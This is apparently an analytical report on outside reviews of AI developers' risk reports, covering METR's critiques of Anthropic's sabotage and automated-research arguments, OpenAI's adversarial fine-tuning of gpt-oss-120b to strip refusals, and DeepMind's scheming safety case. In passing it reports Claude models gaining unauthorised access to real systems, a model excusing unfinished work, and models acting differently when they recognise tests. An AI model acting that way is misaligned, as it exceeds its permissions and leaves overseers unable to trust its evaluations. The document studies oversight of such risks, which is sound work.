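METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) challenges two of these steps. METR thought it likely that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology or cybersecurity, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this. It also objected that a model could do great harm without replacing researchers entirely. If the model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, AI could still advance far faster than before.

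These objections resemble the one about the skilled gang in Alder's safety case, because the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is correct. METR graded both objections significant, and both remained in the updated review.

### The survey of 16 staff

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on its employees' judgement. It surveyed 16 of them on whether modest improvements to the tools around the model could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Seven of METR's nine original objections to this section of Anthropic's report concerned the survey.

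Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Three called it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then messaged these five directly. According to the company, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

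That summary was not quite accurate. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question when asked again, though the company thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR replied that a missing answer should not be counted as a no, and suggested saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR rated the error significant but removed it from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct it.

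The correction does little to strengthen the argument, because the answer scale is a much bigger problem. An employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would both have ticked "unlikely". If all fifteen had put the chance at 45%, the result would have been the same, yet nobody would call that very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

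METR also objected to the small sample, but considered this a minor issue. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of researchers and all had clearly answered no, up to one in six of all researchers could still have disagreed with them, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Employees also knew what the survey was for. Its title referred to ASL-4, the stricter safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate the model's capabilities. Its own trials of AI's effect on programmers also made it doubt that people judge such questions accurately.

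The follow-up went only to people whose answers suggested higher risk. If two of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have asked them about it. A fairer procedure would have contacted everyone, or a random selection from both groups.

In March, METR raised one minor issue with the survey, that the follow-up might have pressured the five to change their answers, and said it was very uncertain how much this mattered. Two months later, METR had the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It no longer saw any reason to suspect strong pressure, but it had found six further issues, three of them significant. The new information may not be the only reason METR found more issues, because the new section relied more heavily on the survey, so METR had reason to examine it more closely.

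Others had noticed the weakness without private access. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model under its existing protections, but was dismayed that the company had based its decision on an employee survey. METR went further by working out exactly what was wrong with the survey and finding the missing answer, which no outsider could have known about.

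### How deep the revisions went

METR published the text of every issue it removed from the two 2026 reviews. The table classifies each issue by the shallowest change that would fully address it. "Sabotage" stands for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and "Research" for the section on automated research.

| Report | Grade | Objection | Depth of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Significant | The argument about harmful goals considers mainly reinforcement learning | New analysis |
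| Sabotage | Significant | Anthropic does not specify what capabilities sabotage would require | New analysis |
| Sabotage | Minor | The denial that the model hides things from monitors ignores its habit of excusing unfinished work | Wording |
| Sabotage | Minor | The comparison with one untrustworthy employee ignores how many more weak points a model could find | Wording |
| Sabotage | Minor | Anthropic does not consider harmful instructions that spread outside the company | New analysis |
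| Sabotage | Minor | One passage mixes the claim that a large spread would be caught with the claim that it would do little harm | Wording |
| Sabotage | Minor | Anthropic gives no reason why poisoned data would struggle against clean data | New analysis |
| Sabotage | Minor | Anthropic gives no reason why self-spreading misalignment would be rare and ineffective | New analysis |
| Sabotage | Minor, already resolved in private | The report omits the model's low score on a test of rare deliberate failures | New evidence |
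| Research | Significant | The summary counts a missing survey answer as a negative one | Wording |
| Research | Minor | The report leaves out the word "modest" when it describes the survey question | Wording |

Five of the eleven issues needed only different wording, and six needed new analysis or evidence. None required a change to a safeguard or to the decision to release the model. The grades do not closely match how much revision each issue needed. For example, the miscounted survey answer was a significant issue, but one sentence could correct it.

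This classification is uncertain because it is based on METR's requests, since METR did not print Anthropic's new text. METR confirms what kind of change Anthropic made in only one case, the low test score, which Anthropic added to the report. Anthropic could have met the complaints about poisoned data and self-spreading misalignment by deleting the unsupported sentences. If so, seven changes would count as wording and four as analysis or evidence.

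The same comparison is not possible for the pilot because METR gave only totals for its earlier version. The known changes include revisions to the passages on training pressure, based on new evidence, and an added description of what Anthropic had redacted.

The short turnaround probably explains some of the shallowness of the revisions. Anthropic sent METR the revised sabotage report within three weeks of sending the original, and six days after receiving METR's draft review. That was enough time to rewrite a paragraph but probably not to design a new test. METR made nine recommendations in its first review and repeated all nine in the second, though Anthropic may have acted on some of them later.

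The longer review of automated research led to even smaller changes. METR made its final submission seven weeks after the review began, but Anthropic would have had to run the survey again with better questions to fix it, because editing the report could not. METR directed most of its advice at future surveys.

### Accepting a conclusion without accepting the argument

METR found the evidence on automated research inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. These judgments are compatible because METR rates separately whether the developer presents its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning holds, and whether METR itself agrees with the claim. When deciding whether it agrees, METR also uses evidence from outside the report.

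In this case, METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside Anthropic's original report. METR had measured the abilities of Opus 4.6 on software tasks and had early results from another test, MirrorCode. The public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the original report to go on.

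METR graded no issue critical because the same outside evidence already gave it other reasons to believe the key conclusion. Without that evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply enough.

The absence of critical issues is therefore weak evidence that a report is good. If Alder's developer had based its safety case only on a survey of its sales staff, but independent tests had shown that Alder could not break into anything, a reviewer using METR's scale would have no critical issue to raise. The same reviewer might raise one about a much better safety case if the model were dangerous.

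METR could avoid the problem by giving two answers, one based only on the developer's report and one based on everything it knows. It nearly did this in its review of automated research. For the sabotage report, it wrote only that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use, so readers cannot tell whether it would still have agreed.

### Reviewing a model already in use

All three reviews began after Anthropic had released the models, and this affected METR's conclusions as well as its influence. The record of public use reassured METR, and a reviewer working before launch would not have had that record.

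Months of uneventful use are stronger evidence against some dangers than others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research, and an 80% chance that the public would hear about it within a few months if it could. After a few quiet months, the chance that it can falls to about 2%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals that it carefully hides, but only a 10% chance that anyone would notice them in the same period. The quiet months lower the chance that it has such goals only to about 9%.

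Anthropic acknowledged this limit, writing that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months to avoid getting caught, although it thought this very unlikely for current models. Public use should therefore have reassured METR more about automated research than about sabotage.

A review before release might have gone differently. Without months of use to weigh against the weak survey, METR might have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on automated research. Anthropic would also have received METR's objections while it could still delay the launch, and none of the three cases shows what it would have done then.

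Readers may also learn little about the developer's newest model from a late review. METR noted that the argument about automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. So readers in May learned that Anthropic's evidence about an older model was inadequate, though the conclusion about that model was probably right.

### The internal review

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed both sabotage reports alongside METR. For the pilot, Bowman and colleagues published the internal review together with METR's. Anthropic's technical staff, including the team, could read the passages that the company redacted from the public Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic asked both internal and external reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

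Anthropic's internal reviewers work alongside the people who ran the tests, while METR had to request information. But Anthropic employs the internal reviewers, and they may share its assumptions. METR brought its own measurements of Claude models, including the cheating runs it cited against Anthropic's alignment tests, though Anthropic could veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews.

METR found that all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report protected Anthropic without depriving the public of much, but that Anthropic could have disclosed some information from one passage with little downside. It also thought that Anthropic should have mentioned operational security when explaining the redaction it made for "public safety reasons".

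METR saw drafts of the internal team's reviews of both sabotage reports, so some of its objections may have come from that team. Its list of removed issues shows that revisions followed its criticism, but doesn't establish that the criticism caused them. The causal link is clearest in cases such as the training pressure in the pilot, where METR describes in order its question, Anthropic's investigation and the resulting revision.

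Anthropic could settle this more often by having the two teams work separately at first and record when they raise each objection. Separate lists would also help estimate how many flaws both teams had missed. Suppose METR raised 20 objections and the internal team 15, with 10 on both lists. The internal team would have found half of METR's objections, and if it also found about half of all flaws, there would be about 30 in total, with about five on neither list. The estimate works only if neither team has seen the other's list. If METR picks up objections from the internal draft, the overlap grows and the estimate of missed flaws is too low.

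### Whether Anthropic published the revisions

Anthropic revised the pilot report before releasing it, and METR confirmed that the published version addressed many of the issues METR had raised.

It is not clear whether the revisions reached the public versions of the two February 2026 reports. When METR (2026) published its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report in March, it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the 3 March version, though not necessarily its exact wording. In May, METR wrote much the same about the section on automated research. It promised a further review if either public update contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

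A copy of the sabotage report on Anthropic's servers still has the original passage on reinforcement learning, which led to one of the two significant issues that METR removed. Anthropic may still have published the revision, since an old file can stay online after a new one appears. Anthropic later corrected the Risk Report's overall assessment for February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The reason was a gap on its human feedback platforms, not the issues on METR's lists.

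The lack of a published revision matters more for the section on automated research. METR reviewed the revised sabotage report, though the public could not read it. But METR removed the two issues about automated research because it expected edits that it had not yet seen in the report. Until Anthropic publishes those edits, the original count of five significant and four minor issues is more accurate for that section. METR recommends that readers use its original review.

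## Case reports: whether criticism carried over into Anthropic's next report

In the spring of 2026, METR aimed much of its advice at documents that Anthropic had not yet written. Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, ran to 186 pages and covered its models up to 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), these included two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and employees were already heavily using the stronger one, Model 2.

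Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low. It attributed the change to incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. METR had agreed with the February rating but disputed the argument for it, so its criticism alone gave Anthropic little reason to raise the rating.

### What became of the recommendations

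In the table below, "partly adopted" means that Anthropic did some of what METR asked for. "Unknown" means that Anthropic may well have followed the advice, but the evidence does not show whether it did.

| METR's recommendation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger staff surveys with more neutral framing | Unknown | Anthropic ran newer surveys and informal polls, which METR used in the autumn |
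| Finer answer scales | Unknown | In later polls, staff estimated how many times more productive AI made them |
| Leading indicators of research speed-up | Partly adopted | In August Anthropic estimated that its models were speeding up its research, and compared the pace with a threshold |
| Study of whether models recognise tests | Partly adopted | Anthropic listed this as a limitation in August and published measurements in November |
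| Alignment tests held out from training decisions | Unknown | The August argument still relies on an alignment assessment |
| Wider monitoring | Unknown | The August report has an appendix on the monitoring of internal use |

If a partly adopted recommendation counts as half, the adoption rate could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. Anthropic could narrow that range with one page of replies to METR's recommendations.

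Anthropic made a larger change to its argument about automated research. In February, it argued mainly that its model could not replace an entry-level researcher, a test METR thought was too narrow. In August, Anthropic asked whether the pace of AI progress had doubled, which also covers models that only assist people. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report.

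This is a deep revision because it changes what the evidence has to show. But METR may not have caused it, since Anthropic needed a new measure anyway. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that its models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

Anthropic also rebuilt its argument about misalignment. The August section has eight main claims, up from four in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and gives rough likelihoods for several of them. For instance, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but that if it has, the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

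The overall risk depends heavily on the first of these claims, as some invented numbers show. If "very unlikely" means 2%, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work, there is a 0.8% chance that such a model exists and its safeguards fail. If the 2% should have been 10%, that chance is 4%. Anthropic bases its low estimate partly on its alignment tests, so it matters how often models recognise that they are being tested.

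Anthropic has since measured how often this happens. For the November system card on Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator examined test transcripts using tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour.

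The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its test conversations, and never in the 43% that it recognises as tests. If it recognises tests at random, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 1.8%, the rate in the conversations it doesn't recognise. If it recognises exactly the scenarios in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the true rate is 44%. Anthropic could narrow this range by running the same scenarios in more and less realistic versions.

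### The October review of misalignment

METR published its first review of the August report on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and did not have the access described in that announcement.

Anthropic commented on the draft review, and in response METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method. Reviewers make mistakes too, and the developer is well placed to find them. The same exchange can also let a developer weaken a valid objection, so it helps that METR said none of its conclusions had changed.

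A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* probably refers to this review. It summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low, much as in the spring.

### The early warning threshold

METR's second review, on automated research, followed on 5 November and led to a more serious disagreement. The disagreement was about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic described in August as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". At that pace, Anthropic would make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by that point the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

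Anthropic wrote in August that it had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Both findings can be true, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. The disagreement matters because the threshold determines when Anthropic's precautions should be in place. METR's objections in the spring had not overturned Anthropic's conclusions, but if METR is right about the threshold, Anthropic's conclusion about it was wrong.

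### The evidence that progress had doubled

METR based this view on its separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and held around 15 interviews with key staff. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, staff surveys and documents about research that models had done on their own. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list at length, along with METR's note that Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive.

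METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold, so the benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it.

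The answer also depends on whether the whole speed-up counts towards the doubling or only the part due to AI, so a developer and a reviewer could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. According to 80,000 Hours, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and counting only that part gives a pace of about 1.7, which is below the threshold. With METR's upper figure of 3, the same calculation gives 2.6, which is above it.

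METR confidently ruled out one other explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute more quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted so long.

Staff reports support the same conclusion but are hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5.

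A rough model shows how a twelvefold gain could be consistent with only a doubling of progress. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work, while the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. Making the first part 12 times as fast makes the whole about 2.0 times as fast. Making it 6 times as fast still gives 1.8, so staff could overestimate their productivity by a factor of two without changing the result much. The share of the work that AI can speed up matters more. If that share is 45%, a twelvefold gain makes the whole only 1.7 times as fast.

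METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot examine one of the most important steps in the argument.

METR also had later evidence than Anthropic. Anthropic finished training two more models, Model 3 and Model 4, after the 15 July cut-off, and it did not have scores for the newest internal models when it wrote the August report. thezvi notes that those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had not sped up overall. Anthropic's judgement may have been reasonable at the time, even if METR's later one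 is more accurate.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than its official review. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold by the time the report appeared.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

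The company's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help competitors speed up theirs. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. They have some grounds for trusting it, because METR reached a conclusion awkward for Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's interpretation while the data stayed private.

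Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought they were the right choice. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, along with new security measures.

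A few days later, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2 and again did not declare the threshold crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi thought this could not be reconciled with METR's estimate. thezvi rejected the possible defence that Anthropic was judging the effect of a particular model while METR's figure referred to the stronger Model 4, noting that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3 and that the two models are close in ability.

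Anthropic had therefore accepted much of METR's evidence without changing its decision about the threshold. This is roughly what the theory of advisory review would predict, because declaring the threshold crossed would be far more burdensome than correcting a survey. However, a few days is little time to reconsider a policy decision, and McCandlish had said that a fuller answer was coming.

### What greater access added

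A reader of only the August report could have noticed that Anthropic was losing confidence and that its tests had saturated, and could have asked how Anthropic would measure a doubling. That reader could not have plotted the scores of unreleased models, ruled out faster growth in training compute, or checked staff interviews against internal data. METR's view of the bottlenecks also changed as it investigated, and a shorter investigation would have ended with a view it later abandoned, which suggests that partial access can be misleading.

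Preparing evidence for a reviewer can also reveal problems to the developer. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Its staff came across the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

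The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage report METR reviewed in March. The incident was relevant to how far the model could be trusted, though it is not proof of hidden bad intentions, because the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. METR could not have found the incident by reading the report more carefully, because Anthropic did not know about it either.

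The two autumn reviews are too weak a comparison to show that high access leads to tougher findings. They covered different sections, and Anthropic may have argued one better than the other. The pace of research can be measured from scores and dates, but a model that hides its goals may leave almost no evidence, even in private data. METR also spent much longer on automated research and worked under different publication terms. With only one review of each kind, the effect of access can't be separated from these other explanations.

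METR could run a better test with little extra effort. Its reviewers would first judge a section from the report alone and record their objections, then receive the private data and judge it again. Any new objections would show what access to the data had added. The closest example so far is METR's second look at the staff survey in May.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The August report also disclosed the gap in safeguards on Anthropic's human feedback platforms that led the company to correct its February rating. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on the platforms from May 2025 to April 2026.

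Suppose Alder's developer has a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests, but the filter is switched off for a tenth of the traffic. It then blocks only about 89% of dangerous requests overall, so the safety case could describe the filter accurately and still be wrong about the risk. A reviewer probably won't discover this by reading the safety case, but could ask for a list of every place where people use the model and evidence that the filter runs in each. The developer's engineers might find the gap while answering.

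thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company some credit for admitting to mistakes that it did not have to disclose. Outsiders still depend on Anthropic to find such mistakes, unless a reviewer can look for them independently.

SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, has examined how an outside review of this part of a Risk Report could work. An assessor would need all the non-public data behind the developer's decision and answers to follow-up questions, and could then publish a conclusion about the risk. Anthropic disclosed no such independent assessment for Mythos 5.1, a later model, even though its own judgement relied largely on subjective evidence.

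The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives outsiders more information. Anthropic had teams use the model on difficult biological tasks for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

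thezvi agreed with that decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. If Anthropic named a number before the next trial, such as a feasibility score of 6, a reviewer could check the result against it. Without one, Anthropic can decide after each trial that the latest increase is still not enough.

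## Case reports: OpenAI's open-weight model tests and Google DeepMind's safety case

METR's first three reviews of Anthropic's reports began after the models were already in use. In the summer of 2025, by contrast, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its safety tests of gpt-oss-120b before it released the model, and then published an account of what it had changed. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, and a group that had little contact with the company reviewed it the following spring.

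### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and train it further. After the release, OpenAI can't withdraw a copy or add a safeguard to it. Developers of other open-weight models had estimated the danger by measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests. As Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, this misses attackers who retrain the model.

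The OpenAI team therefore acted as an attacker would, training one version of the model to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed the attacker was skilled and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

These versions scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on nearly every test. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b was also below High, and OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025.

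OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company chose a methodology review because few organisations outside the major AI companies could have repeated this work. This saved money and time, but the reviewers could not find out whether they would have got the same results.

### What the reviewers were allowed to recommend

OpenAI chose METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang as reviewers. It gave them an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, and its researchers answered questions for an hour. The draft contained preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini, so the reviewers could criticise the method before OpenAI finished applying it to gpt-oss-120b.

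According to METR, OpenAI accepted only advice that was relevant to catastrophic risk and improved either the evaluations or the elicitation (the effort to draw out everything a model can do). The advice also had to be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the rules had allowed advice on safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, or what might happen if someone richer than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained it.

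Fourteen business days is enough time to rerun a test, but probably not to commission a long study. The rule also makes the adoption rate look better, because it leaves time-consuming recommendations out of the count. METR found that OpenAI had carried out 8 of its 17 recommendations, or 47%. Suppose METR had held back ten more because each would have taken two months, and OpenAI would have rejected them all. Without the rule, the rate would have been 8 of 27, or 30%.

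### What OpenAI adopted

METR marked 6 of its 17 recommendations as highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of these and partly addressed the sixth.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones carried out | All carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
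| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR also wrote that OpenAI claimed to have adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, one more than the total from the table. The extra one may be the one METR considered only partly addressed. By METR's figures, OpenAI carried out 83% of the urgent recommendations but only 27% of the others.

Two of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so METR thought it especially important for deciding whether a model would count as High. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also trained the attack version on more material of this kind, in case the model had scored badly only for lack of practice.

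Another urgent recommendation was to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of skill. The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. Without this distinction, a reader might conclude that the model didn't know the answers.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release, combines the advice of all three reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent. OpenAI acted on 9 of the urgent ones and 2 of the 10 less urgent ones.

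These totals do not match METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked 6 of them urgent, the other reviewers made only 5, which is too few to include the remaining 6 of the 12 urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged, split or regraded some of the advice. Its appendix also describes 10 adopted recommendations, not 11. A numbered list of all 22, with the name of each reviewer, would resolve these discrepancies.

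Eight of the 10 changes in the appendix involved some new testing, training or analysis. The other two only clarified the text, by describing the assumed attacker and the experts whose scores served as a comparison. This classification relies on OpenAI's short descriptions, because the company treats its drafts as confidential. By comparison, 5 of the 11 issues that METR removed from its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports needed only different wording.

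The largest addition was a test of laboratory troubleshooting, for which scientists wrote up 52 procedures that are not available online. OpenAI lists the test as a response to the reviewers. However, OpenAI had to recruit experts, check their questions and have 12 other scientists take the test, so work on it may have started before the review.

None of the changes affected a safeguard or the decision to release the model. The scope rule had excluded advice on safeguards, and the new evidence mostly supported what OpenAI already believed. For example, one reviewer asked for stronger tools around the model in the cybersecurity tests. Wallace and colleagues tried several additional methods, and none raised the scores by more than four percentage points. This result is still useful, because a low score is stronger evidence after a serious attempt to raise it.

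### What OpenAI refused

OpenAI published its reasons for refusing three urgent recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted every evaluation to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- A reviewer wanted ProtocolQA removed from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope.
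- A reviewer wanted a comparison of open and closed models that counted refusals as zero. OpenAI replied that its closed models hardly ever refused these questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the comparison would reveal little.

All three probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR considered its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed. If so, one reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA while METR wanted OpenAI to test it more thoroughly, and OpenAI could not have fully satisfied both. An adoption rate below 100% can therefore come from disagreement among the reviewers as well as resistance from the developer.

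OpenAI gave METR its reasons for not adopting the remaining recommendations, but the model card explains only these three, so outsiders cannot judge the other eight refusals.

### The missing risk threshold

In its sixth urgent recommendation, METR recommended that OpenAI state clearly what would make a model High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

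o3 shows why this matters. It had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. If a model is High when it beats them on most tests, o3 was High. If it has to beat them on every test, o3 was not. Comparing gpt-oss-120b with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI classified o3 correctly.

Whether a model passes also depends on which expert score is the threshold. On one multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model beat the 80th percentile of experts, which was 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%, which comes from taking their most common answer to each question.

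OpenAI lists clearer expert baselines among the changes it made, but its two documents still describe the ProtocolQA baseline differently. The model card gives 54% as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues give it as the 80th percentile.

One argument for holistic judgement is that tests can be faulty. The first version of ProtocolQA gave scores that were too high, and a company following a fixed rule might have classified a model based on them. But OpenAI could publish a threshold and explain any departure from it. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing.

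### Whether the reviewers agreed with OpenAI

OpenAI published many of the reviewers' requests, but not whether the reviewers agreed with its conclusion. METR's post, which OpenAI had to approve, is about the methods. A reviewer could accept every test result and still think a model this capable should count as High, especially without a published threshold. OpenAI could have asked each of the three reviewers for the probability that gpt-oss-120b was High and published their answers.

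SecureBio did run its own tests and found that the attack version of gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available at the time, but was less reliable than o3. Two stronger open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out before OpenAI's release. OpenAI itself compared gpt-oss-120b with them and concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That conclusion therefore depends partly on comparisons that SecureBio did not make, because its tests predated the two newer models.

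### DeepMind's argument about scheming

DeepMind's safety case was about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

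This lets DeepMind avoid the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good. Critics can still challenge the argument by showing that a model could do severe harm with less skill than DeepMind assumes, or that the tests do not prove it lacks the skill. The reviewers tried both, though they praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

### How the review worked

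Arcadia Impact, which runs an AI governance taskforce, led the review. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method for safety-critical systems that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had developed with John Rushby. A reviewer breaks the safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and searches each part for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt it. The author then has to resolve each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

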